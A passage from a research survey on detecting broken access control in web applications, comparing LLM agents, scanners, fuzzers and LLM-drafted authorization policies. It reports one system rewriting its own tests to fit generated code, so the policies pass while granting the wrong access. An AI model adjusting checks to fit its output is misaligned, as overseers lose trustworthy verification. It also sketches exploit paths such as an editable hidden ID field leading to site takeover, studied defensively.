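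Other detectors infer the rule from the database schema. If the invoice table has a column for the owning account, the detector can guess that only that account should read the invoice. This works even when every route omits the check, if the developer or the model recorded an owner. It can raise false alarms, because an application may record who created a document that everyone is supposed to read.

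### Coding agents and where the check sits

A language model can weigh all these clues together by reading the code, much as a human reviewer would. In 2025, Semgrep gave three coding agents a simple prompt and no special tools, and asked them to find every object-level flaw in a set of real open-source applications. They found 15 previously unknown flaws and raised 93 false alarms.

Semgrep's researchers sorted the reports by where the application kept its authorization check. The table shows how many reports in each group were real:

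| Location of the check | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | Codex, GPT-5-Codex | Codex, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was none | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 | no reports |
| In one function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 4 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| Applied automatically by the framework | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 | no reports |

(The first column adds up to 14 real flaws, although Semgrep's overall count for Claude Code is 13.)

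Claude Code did fairly well when everything relevant was in one place. One of its discoveries was in Indico, a conference-management application, where a function returned a user's account details. In simplified form:

```python
def export_user(self, user):               # user is the caller
    user = User.get(self._user_id)         # now user is the requested person
    if not user.can_be_modified(user):     # may this person edit their own account?
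        raise HTTPAPIError('You do not have access to that info', 403)
```

The second line overwrites the caller with the person whose details the caller requested. The check then tests whether that person may edit their own account, which is always true. Any user could therefore read anyone's details. An analyser that only tests whether a check exists would pass this code.

All 37 of Claude Code's reports in the last two rows were false alarms. In a typical one, the function that returned a project contained no check, but it called a function in another file that compared the project's owner with the caller. In another, the page inherited an administrators-only rule from its parent class. In both cases, the agent stopped reading before it reached the code that restricted access.

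These figures measure how many reports were wrong. Nobody knew the total number of flaws, so the figures can't show how many the agents missed. The models are also more than a year old. The newer agents in Deng and colleagues' audit did better, with just over half of their candidates confirmed, but that figure covers all kinds of flaw.

### Reading every route

ABSENTIA, the detector that Duarte and colleagues built, is meant to stop an agent from wandering through the code and giving up early. It needs only the source code and never runs the application. It works as follows:

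1. An agent looks through the folders and dependencies to identify the web framework, the database and the login library. It also works out how the application separates its users, which might be by ownership, by ranked roles or by both.
2. Two more agents independently identify the expressions that the application uses for its routes, request values, database queries and authorization checks. In Indico, for example, `_bp.add_url_rule` declares a route and `session.user` is the caller.
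3. An ordinary pattern search finds every place where these expressions occur. The result is a graph that links each route to the code behind it.
4. An agent takes one route at a time. It reads the code that serves the route, follows the calls into other files, and lists the properties that the route should guarantee.
5. For each property, the agent looks for the code that enforces it and tries to describe a request that the application would accept but the property forbids. If it succeeds, it reports the property, the code and the request.
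6. Other agents look for pairs of routes that are dangerous only in combination. One route might let users choose the name of an uploaded file, for instance, while another serves uploaded files without checking their type.

On the invoice page, the property would be that only the account that owns an invoice receives it. A customer would violate this property by logging in normally and requesting another account's invoice by its number.

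The agent infers this property from the route and the data model, so it doesn't need nine correct neighbours to compare against. In principle, ABSENTIA could catch a check that the application omits everywhere. But the published results don't separate such cases, and an agent that reads consistently insecure code might infer that the owners meant to share the data.

### Before and after the fix

Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on BAC-BENCH, a benchmark of 30 publicly disclosed flaws from 25 open-source applications written in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. It is unrelated to the repair benchmark of the same name. Fifteen of the flaws are object-level, and another ten involve operations with no authorization check. The applications have a median of 220 routes and 151,000 lines of server code.

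Every flaw comes with two versions of the application, one from before the developers fixed it and one from after. For full credit, a tool must report the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the fixed one. A tool that flagged every route as suspicious would find all 30 flaws but would not get full credit, because it would also report them in the fixed versions. A language model judged whether each report described the right flaw, and it agreed with a human researcher in 81 of 85 cases.

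ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. It kept reporting two of them after they were fixed, so it received full credit for 17. An undirected agent with the same model but no route graph found three.

The researchers also tested a version that examined every route but did not have to construct a violating request. In the table below, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether a sample of each system's reports was correct:

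| System | Flaws found (of 30) | Reports per application | Reports judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6 |
| One route at a time | 18 | 119 | 40.5 |
| Full ABSENTIA | 19 | 77 | 50.8 |

Checking the application route by route accounts for nearly all the flaws ABSENTIA found. The undirected agent could take 200 steps but used only 59 on average, and in 24 of its 30 runs it stopped because it considered the job finished. A larger share of its reports were correct than of ABSENTIA's, but it made far fewer. If the sampled rates hold for all the reports, it made about four correct reports per application, compared with 39 for ABSENTIA.

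Requiring a violating request cut the number of reports by a third, and the tool still found as many of the known flaws. But the requirement probably didn't make the reports more accurate. A human reviewer who didn't know which system had written each report confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's and 43% of those from the version without this step. A developer who runs ABSENTIA should therefore expect more than half of its reports to be wrong. The tool also gives most of its reports its highest confidence rating, so the ratings are little help in deciding which reports to check first.

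Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes missing from the graph. For the other eight, an agent read the right route but didn't report the flaw. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, read the same 27 mapped routes and reported 22 flaws instead of 19, but it found none of the three missing routes. Unmapped routes are the more serious failure because no agent will examine them.

Results also vary between runs. On the eight smallest applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average. Five runs together found 75%, but only 50% turned up in every run. A run costs a median of $44 and up to $316 for the largest application. Later runs can cost less because a typical code change leaves 37% of the earlier verdicts usable.

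ABSENTIA ran on MiniMax-2.5, an open model well behind today's best. The researchers chose it so that companies could keep private code on their own machines. They didn't test the undirected agent with a stronger model, which might explore more thoroughly and narrow the gap. A list of what remains unread would probably still help any model that has hundreds of routes to cover.

### Two accounts and a marker

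Running the application gives more direct evidence. A tester can log in as one user and try to reach another user's data. It is hard to tell whether the attempt succeeded, because pages differ for many reasons and an attack may return an error page that looks normal.

Liu and colleagues solved this for reads in their repair benchmark by planting a marker, a long random string that nobody could guess. For the invoice page, the test would go like this:

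1. Put the marker in the notes of an invoice that belongs to Alice.
2. Log in as Bob and request that invoice by its number.
3. Search the response for the exact marker. If it is there, Bob has read Alice's data.
4. Log in as Alice, make the same request and check that the marker appears.

The fourth step is easy to leave out. If Bob's response has no marker, the application may have refused him correctly. But it may also refuse everyone, or the test may have used the wrong address or an expired login. Alice's request helps to tell these cases apart:

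| Alice receives the marker | Bob receives the marker | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Correct for this pair of users |
| yes | yes | Under-restriction |
| no | no | Over-restriction, or a broken test |
| no | yes | Both kinds of error |

Liu and colleagues note that an application's existing tests concentrate on general functions and rarely exercise the particular operation and roles involved in an access-control flaw. They therefore wrote a functional test for each flaw. They confirmed that each test passed and each attack succeeded on the original application, so that a later failure could be attributed to a change in the code.

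The test needs somebody to decide that Alice may read this invoice and Bob may not, but it doesn't need a full policy. In the repair benchmark, that decision came from the vulnerability reports. A model can also propose such decisions, but then somebody has to confirm them.

### When the response reveals nothing

Write operations are harder to test because the server's reply often doesn't show whether anything changed. *BACScan*, by a different team (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives two examples. In the auction application WeBid, an attacker could change another user's name, but the reply contained only the attacker's own details. A scanner that looked for the victim's data in the reply would miss the flaw. In the shop application SuperMarket, the server redirected the browser to the order list whether or not a deletion had worked. A scanner that compared the replies to the two users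 would find them identical and raise a false alarm.

The direct way to detect an unauthorized change is to look in the database. In the repair benchmark, the test sends an unauthorized change containing a marker, then reads the victim's record to see whether the marker is there. It also logs in as the victim and views the record through the application to confirm that real users can see the change. For a deletion, it checks whether the record is gone. Each test creates the data it needs and restores everything afterwards, because one test could otherwise delete a record that the next one depends on.

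BACScan gets a similar result without access to the database or the source code. While exploring the application as the victim, it enters random strings into forms and records which other pages display them. For example, it may find that an address entered on the order form later appears in the order list. It then submits the form from the attacker's account with a new string, logs back in as the victim and checks the order list for the new string. To test deletions, it first creates a new record, because its exploration may already have deleted the old one.

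The researchers compared BACScan with Burp Suite, a commercial scanner, and EvoCrawl, a research tool, on 57 write flaws and 41 read flaws:

| Tool | Write flaws found (of 57) | False alarms on writes | Read flaws found (of 41) | False alarms on reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACScan | 53 | 0 | 36 | 8 |
| Burp Suite | 31 | 19 | 35 | 15 |
| EvoCrawl | 17 | 16 | 23 | 9 |

The comparison favours BACScan, because BACScan itself had discovered 54 of the 98 flaws. It found 35 of the 44 flaws that were already known. Still, the difference between its results for reads and writes is convincing. For reads, BACScan uses the same kind of response comparison as the other tools, and it found only one more flaw than Burp Suite. Its large advantage is in writes, where it checks the victim's page.

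It missed nine of the known flaws, seven of them on pages it never reached. The other two involved requests with no text field to hold a marker. One of those two flaws let anyone relist a closed auction by sending only the auction's number.

BACScan infers the policy from what each user can reach by clicking through the site. It treats a page as public if both accounts can reach it and see the same content. This is a sensible guess, but it will hide some errors. For example, if the application mistakenly gives every customer a link to the same list of all invoices, the scanner will classify the list as public.

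### Watching the database queries

*BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) tests PHP applications by combining a fuzzer with a view into the database. One test case shows the kind of flaw it looks for. A WordPress shop plug-in sent a hidden field, `customer_id`, with the value 0 whenever a manager created a customer. If the manager changed the 0 to the administrator's ID, the plug-in overwrote the administrator's record. The manager could then enter her own email address, request a password reset and take over the site.

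The method has four steps:

1. BACFuzz explores the application with an account for each role and records which requests appear for which roles.
2. It sends the requests that appear only for a higher role from a lower-role account.
3. For the other requests, a language model picks out the hidden fields that seem to identify records. The fuzzer replaces their values with identifiers that it has seen elsewhere.
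4. Small additions to PHP's database functions record every query. The fuzzer reports a possible object-level flaw if a swapped identifier selects the record in a query that changes data, and that identifier doesn't appear on the account's own pages. It then repeats the attack with other values to rule out a coincidence.

The fuzzer BACFuzz detected 16 of 17 known flaws in 20 test cases. It missed one in the shop software PrestaShop because it searched for a module's name, which PrestaShop had converted to the number 64 before querying the database.

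The fuzzer also found 26 new flaws. Dharmaadi and colleagues describe its false-positive rate as low, but it also raised 14 false alarms. All 14 came from the six largest applications, where it found only seven new flaws. Some were coincidences, such as a swapped value of 1 in a query that happened to concern customer number 1. In others, the fuzzer reported its own legitimate access to a record it had created during the test.

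The method also has a large gap because it covers only queries that change data. It cannot confirm flaws that only reveal information, such as the one on the invoice page. It also misses flaws that appear only after a user has taken certain steps, such as turning on a feature.

### Asking the developer for notes

ANOTA, the tool from the fuzzing experiment at the start of this section, gets the missing rule from a person. A developer or security analyst adds short annotations to the code to describe what should never happen. This one could go just before the lines that delete a user:

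```python
EXECUTION.BLOCK(user.type != 'admin')
```

If an ordinary user's request reaches that point, ANOTA crashes the program on purpose, and a normal fuzzer can detect the crash. With annotations, the same fuzzer found all 35 flaws in the deliberately vulnerable applications, after finding none without them.

ANOTA detected 43 of 47 known flaws in real Python applications. The person who wrote the annotations knew each flaw's type but not its location. ANOTA also found 22 new flaws, with two false alarms, after about an hour of annotation per project.

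Most of this evidence isn't about authorization. Only three of the 47 known flaws fall under the authorization entries in MITRE's Top 25, although ANOTA detected all three. The new flaws were mainly passwords written to log files, unsafe uploads and ways to run unwanted code, and at most one or two concerned permissions.

The study's 11 student volunteers also found access control the hardest part. They annotated six applications they had never seen before. On five, their annotations caught the known flaw in 51 of 55 attempts. On the sixth, which had an unprotected programming interface, only four of the 11 succeeded. To write the right annotation, they had to know that the interface should have required authorization.

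Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ANOTA isn't ideal for finding such flaws, since a developer who knows that a page needs protection can simply protect it. Annotations are more useful when many routes lead to the same sensitive operation. For example, one annotation on the code that deletes users can expose any route that reaches it without the right check, including routes an agent adds later.

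The false-alarm figures below come from different applications and different kinds of report, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Required inputs | Errors it finds | Errors it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis with general rules | Source code | Missing standard guards | Application-specific rules (all 30 flaws in BAC-BENCH) | Not measured for authorization |
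| Comparison of similar routes | Source code with several similar routes, most of them correct | A check missing from a few routes | A check missing everywhere | Not measured here |
| Coding agents in Semgrep's test | Source code and a simple prompt | Mostly flaws visible in one function or file | Unknown | 93 of 108 reports (86%) |
| ABSENTIA, from Duarte and colleagues | Source code and about $44 of model use | Missing and wrong checks (19 of 30) | Routes missing from its graph, and flaws its agents misread | 58% in the human-reviewed sample |
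| Marker and database tests, from Liu and colleagues | Running application, two accounts, database access and an expected result for each request | Under-restriction and over-restriction in the requests tested | Requests that nobody thought to test | Not measured |
| BACScan | Running application and accounts for attacker and victims | Unauthorized reads and writes | Pages it cannot reach, and writes with no field for a marker | 0 of 53 write reports, 8 of 44 read reports (18%) |
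| BACFuzz, from Dharmaadi and colleagues | Running PHP application, an account for each role and access to its queries | Unauthorized changes to data | Flaws that only reveal data or need earlier steps | 14 of 40 new reports (35%) |
| ANOTA, from Wang and colleagues | Source code, running application and about an hour of annotation | Violations of the annotated rules | Rules that the annotator doesn't know | 2 of 24 new reports (8%), few about authorization |

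## Where the intended policy comes from and who confirms it

Every test or proof compares a program with a statement of what it should do, such as a verification plan or a tester's decision that Bob may not read Alice's invoice. If the statement is wrong, wrong code will pass even a perfectly accurate check. Some researchers derive the statement from an application's existing code and documents, while others translate it from written requirements. Both groups need a way to confirm that they have understood the source.

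### A policy pieced together from a repository

The tool described in *Reparo* works without a written specification. Its running example is a bookstore application in which no single file sets out who may view a book. According to the README, publishers can view their own books, but it doesn't define "own". The schema gives each book an `owner` field, which the code sets to the publisher's username. The rule `principal == resource.owner` emerges only when these three sources are combined. A code comment adds an exception that lets a publisher called Dante open one of William's books.

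The tool, Reparo, assembles such a policy in five steps:

1. It splits the code, comments and documentation into natural pieces, such as functions and sections, and keeps those whose vocabulary best matches the application's terms for users, records and actions. It discards any piece that contains the developers' own policy.
2. Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafts a policy from this evidence, with the language's grammar and some corrected mistakes as guidance.
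3. The language's official validator checks the draft. If it reports errors, the model revises the policy, up to four times in Cedar and twice in other languages.
4. GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.2 reads the same evidence and writes test requests. Each has an expected decision and the line numbers that support it. Where the evidence allows, the model writes a pair of requests that differ in one condition, so that the policy should allow one and deny the other.
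5. The tool runs the tests on the policy. For each disagreement, the test-writing model rereads the evidence and keeps or corrects its expected decision. It also adds tests for rules that no test has reached.

In the bookstore, the third step repaired a rule about premium offers for customers who have been members for at least two years. The draft used the optional field `yearsAsMember` without checking that it was present, which Cedar's validator rejects.

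The researchers tried the tool on 228 public repositories in three policy languages: Cedar; OpenFGA, which derives access from relationships such as membership; and Rego, the rule language of the widely used engine Open Policy Agent. Each repository took about five minutes and cost $0.55 to $1.57. The ranges below cover different combinations of models.

| Language | Repositories | Valid after repair (%) | Decisions that agree with the tests (%) | Sampled tests judged correct by people (%) |
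|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 75 | 100 | 98.2–99.6 | 96.9 |
| Cedar | 53 | 99.1–100 | 82.0–86.5 | 93.1 |
| Rego | 100 | 99.0–100 | 76.3–80.2 | 91.5 |

Agreement falls as the decisions become more complicated. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depend on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depend on six or more. The Cedar figures are also less impressive than they look, because a policy that denied everything would agree with about 45% of the tests. For OpenFGA and Rego, the test-writing model receives the names used in the draft policy, so it can't test a relationship that the draft left out.

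The different kinds of evidence seem to complement each other. On 12 Cedar repositories, agreement was 91.9% when the model had all the evidence, 63.8% with code alone and 57.9% with documentation alone. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the tests came from all the evidence, so a policy drafted from only part of it was bound to miss some of them.

### A valid policy can still be the wrong one

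Reparo does not use the developers' own policies as an answer key, because many of them fail their language's official validator. The validators rejected 55.7% of Cedar statements, 52.7% of Rego policies and 40.6% of OpenFGA models.

A validator doesn't check whether a policy gives the right people access, so these figures don't measure authorization errors. One monitoring platform with 75,000 GitHub stars failed validation only because a configuration file was missing. Once the researchers added the file, the policy files passed without any rule changes.

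A valid policy can also be wrong. In a photo-sharing application from the same study, the developers' policy let one named user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos. Reparo's policy lets any logged-in user view it. Both policies are valid, and Reparo's passed all 16 of its tests. The researchers consider the change an improvement because it extends access to the intended audience, and they may be right, given the album's name. But if the owners meant to admit only JoePublic, the new policy exposes the photos to every account. The tests could not detect this because the models' input never included JoePublic's name.

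Reparo also tells the drafting model to follow the code when sources conflict. That makes sense for documenting what an application does, but it is risky for finding flaws. Suppose that, according to the README, customers can see only their own invoices, but the invoice page lacks the ownership check. The drafted policy would then let every customer read every invoice, treating the bug as intended behavior.

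### The assigned nurse

Written requirements avoid that particular trap, but a model can still lose part of their meaning. Vatsal Gupta, a security engineer at Apple, warned in SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift* that generated access policies often compile and still grant the wrong access, for example because a condition about region, department or ownership has disappeared. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, give the example of a rule about "the assigned nurse", which a model may turn into this condition:

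```rego
input.subject.role == "nurse"
```

The line is valid Rego, but it admits every nurse in the hospital.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy try to prevent such losses by breaking the translation into smaller steps:

1. A model resolves pronouns and splits the text into separate policy statements.
2. It extracts six parts from each statement: the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose.
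3. A program checks these parts against the organisation's list of permitted terms.
4. The model writes Rego from the parts, using only those terms. A compiler and a style checker report errors, and the model gets up to three rounds to fix them.
5. Two fixed checks compare the code with the original sentence. One looks for phrases such as "their own records" and requires an ownership condition. The other does the same for words such as "pending".
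6. The system generates a positive test, which the policy should allow, and a negative test, which it should deny.

The researchers compared this pipeline with a single prompt to the same Claude model on 372 statements from requirements documents. They counted a policy as correct if it compiled, satisfied the style checker and passed both tests. The pipeline produced a correct policy for 50.3% of the statements, and the single prompt did so for 15.3%.

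Most of that gap arises because the single prompt produced no code for 295 of the 372 statements, and a slightly different prompt might have changed that. On the 77 statements for which both methods wrote code, the pipeline got 90.9% right and the single prompt 74.0%. The pipeline also rejected 166 statements for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the researchers had chosen the 372 statements because the dataset's annotations listed all three for each one.

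On those 77 statements, the pipeline included the ownership condition in all five cases that needed one, compared with two for the single prompt. It wrote the required prohibition in seven of eight cases, compared with three for the single prompt. These samples are small, and the pipeline's fifth step partly explains the ownership result because it checks specifically for missing ownership conditions.

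The two tests are a weaker safeguard than they sound, because the system adjusts them to fit the code. If a rule requires a field that the positive test lacks, the system adds the field. If a negative test accidentally meets all the rule's conditions, the system changes the test so that one condition fails. For the rule about the assigned nurse, the result could be:

| Request to read a patient's record | Intended | Policy's decision | In the test suite? |
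|---|---|---|---|
| From a nurse | allow, if assigned | allow | yes, as the positive test |
| From a receptionist | deny | deny | yes, as the negative test |
| From a nurse assigned to a different patient | deny | **allow** | no |

Both tests pass, and only a test written from the original sentence by someone who noticed the word "assigned" would expose the fault. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that a policy and its tests can share errors, and they plan to separate the two in future work.

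### Translating the rule back into English

Another way to check a translation is to reverse it and compare the result with the original. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, do this for NGAC, a standard from NIST that stores a policy as a graph of users, resources and permissions. Their method works as follows:

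1. For each sentence, a model fills in a fixed form that records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition.
2. An ordinary program, with no model in it, converts the forms into the graph.
3. A template turns each rule back into a plain English sentence.
4. In a separate call, a model compares that sentence with the original. It decides whether the original states this rule, and whether the resource is the same, broader, narrower or different.
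5. Five fixed checks cover cases that the comparison can't see. One flags a sentence that contains a word such as "may" or "must" but produced no permission or duty.
6. A person reviews everything that the comparison or the fixed checks flag.

Suppose a sentence lets staff see a patient's medical identifier, but the extracted rule opens the whole record. The graph is still well formed, so checks of its structure usually miss the error. Of 120 planted errors of this kind, an earlier structural checker found 11 and the comparison found 109. The comparison found 94.6% of 650 planted errors of six kinds, and it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct permissions.

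The method also did well on real output. The researchers ran it on 714 sentences from public requirements documents and marked every result without knowing which system had produced it. They judged 95.7% of the method's results faithful to the original sentence, compared with 89.5% when the same model wrote rules directly and 90.2% for their own earlier system, which used several commercial models. Only 44.5% of the new system's results matched the dataset's reference rules exactly, largely because one sentence can be correctly expressed as a rule in several ways.

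The checks sent 75 of the 714 sentences to human review. Of these, 26 had real errors, 24 had minor problems and 25 were fine. The checks missed another five sentences with real errors, which would remain even if the reviewer corrected every flagged error. In three of those five, the system had dropped a condition, the same error as with the assigned nurse. It dropped a condition in only four sentences overall, so the checks caught just one of these errors. A rule without its condition still resembles the original sentence, which may be why the comparing model accepts it.

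The researchers also loaded the policies into NIST's own engine and sent 390 access requests. The engine gave the expected answer every time. It can't evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes", so this version of the policies granted conditional permissions at all times. The researchers then made a stricter version without those permissions, which changed the decision on 23 of the 390 requests. The engine again gave the expected answer every time, because the researchers had worked out the expected answers from whichever version they were testing. Such a test can show that the engine follows its policy, but not that the policy is right.

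### One misreading, copied three times

These gaps become more serious when one model does all the work. Suppose a company has this requirement: "A manager must approve every payment. For payments over €10,000, a director must also approve." A payment over €10,000 needs both approvals, but the model concludes that the director's approval replaces the manager's.

The model writes the policy from this reading, and then the tests. For a payment of €20,000, the four possible cases are:

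| Manager approved | Director approved | Company's intention | Generated policy | Generated test expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | allow | allow | allow |
| yes | no | deny | deny | deny |
| no | yes | deny | **allow** | **allow** |
| no | no | deny | deny | deny |

All four tests pass, and together they cover every combination. When the company asks the same model to review the code, it reports that directors can approve large payments, as required. If the model had also written the verification plan, Cedar's solver would correctly prove that the policy satisfies it. Yet a director can now push through a large payment that no manager has seen. (AutoCedar has a reviewer approve the reading of each sentence before a model writes the policy, but a reviewer with the same misunderstanding would approve this one.)

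*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured a version of this effect in ordinary programming. The researchers collected faulty solutions that five models had written for short Python tasks, then had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

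Writing the tests first is therefore an easy improvement, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. Both rates are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect. Some faults may also come from misreading the description, and a model that reads the same description again can make the same mistake even if it hasn't seen the code.

Self-review works better when the requirement is clear. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code after a solver had proved it vulnerable, and they identified the problem in 70 of 89 cases. They could draw on existing knowledge of the flaws, but no such knowledge would help a model correct its misreading of "also".

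### What a second model adds

Using another company's model for the tests or the review should help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect among models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two independent judges are each wrong on 8% of items, both are wrong on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 4.9%, so the second judge would repeat roughly six in ten of the first one's errors.

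A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each, provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. This figure comes from the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, here 0.206.

Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower (0.07), but a panel that mixed them was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models by themselves.

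This evidence applies only loosely to authorization, because two judges choosing between two answers must agree when both are wrong, whereas models can misread a requirement in different ways. Habib and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating their comparison with gpt-oss-20b, which is from a different family than the model that extracted the rules. It found 24 of the 31 real errors, compared with 26 for the original model, and the two together found 27, one more than the original alone. Reparo uses different model families for its policies and tests, but the researchers didn't try using the same family for both, so their results can't show how much the separation helps.

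Where a model gets its information probably matters more than which model it is. In Reparo, both models read the same repository, and if the repository never mentions that an invoice is private, neither has a good basis for the rule. The researchers found AutoCedar's 19 faulty certificates because they had an independently produced correct policy to compare them with. Outside a benchmark, someone who knows what the application is for has to supply such a policy.

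### What human reviewers notice

In practice, that person is usually a developer who reads the generated code, and review is often incomplete. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the generated code. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% said that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code. Only 21% relied on another developer to check the output. These answers are self-reported and the sample was not representative, so careful review could well be less common.

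In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just discussed it. Only two noticed a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out.

One of the tasks was to build a page that updates a user's profile. In one session, the generated code took the user's identity from the request, roughly like this:

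```python
user_id = request.json["user_id"]   # whatever the sender typed
```

The generated profile page should have taken the user's identity from the login session. As written, it had an object-level authorization flaw that let anyone edit anyone else's profile. Of the six engineers who attempted this task, one spotted the flaw at once and no one else raised it, although the generated code may not have had the same flaw in every session. The sample is very small and the model is old. The stakes were also low, and one participant said he wouldn't accept the same output at work.

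Earlier user studies disagreed about whether AI assistance makes developers' code less secure. As Morkonda and colleagues recount, Perry and colleagues found that developers with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code, while Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference on low-level tasks in C. Perry and colleagues also found that developers with an assistant were more likely to believe their code was secure.

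Newer evidence suggests that developers often know that AI tools can cause problems but still don't check them closely, which simple overconfidence doesn't describe very well. Most of the engineers whom Bappy and colleagues interviewed rated their trust in AI code between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several described vulnerabilities they had caught in the past, but they mostly didn't act on their doubts during the task. Wu and colleagues found something similar when developers approve an agent's actions, such as running a command or reading a file. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

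In these studies, developers had to notice a missing rule by themselves. People may do much better when shown a specific request and asked whether the application should allow it. Reparo's reviewers took 30 to 60 seconds to judge each test case against its evidence, though they sometimes disagreed at first, most often on the Rego cases. The owner of the payment system wouldn't need to read Rego or Cedar to answer "May a director release €20,000 if no manager has approved it?"

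None of these studies measured how accurately application owners answer such questions. The choice of questions would also matter. Asking only about requests on which the policy and the tests disagree would miss a misreading common to both. In the payment example, the policy and its tests agree on all four cases, so the owner would also have to see some decisions that had already passed the tests.
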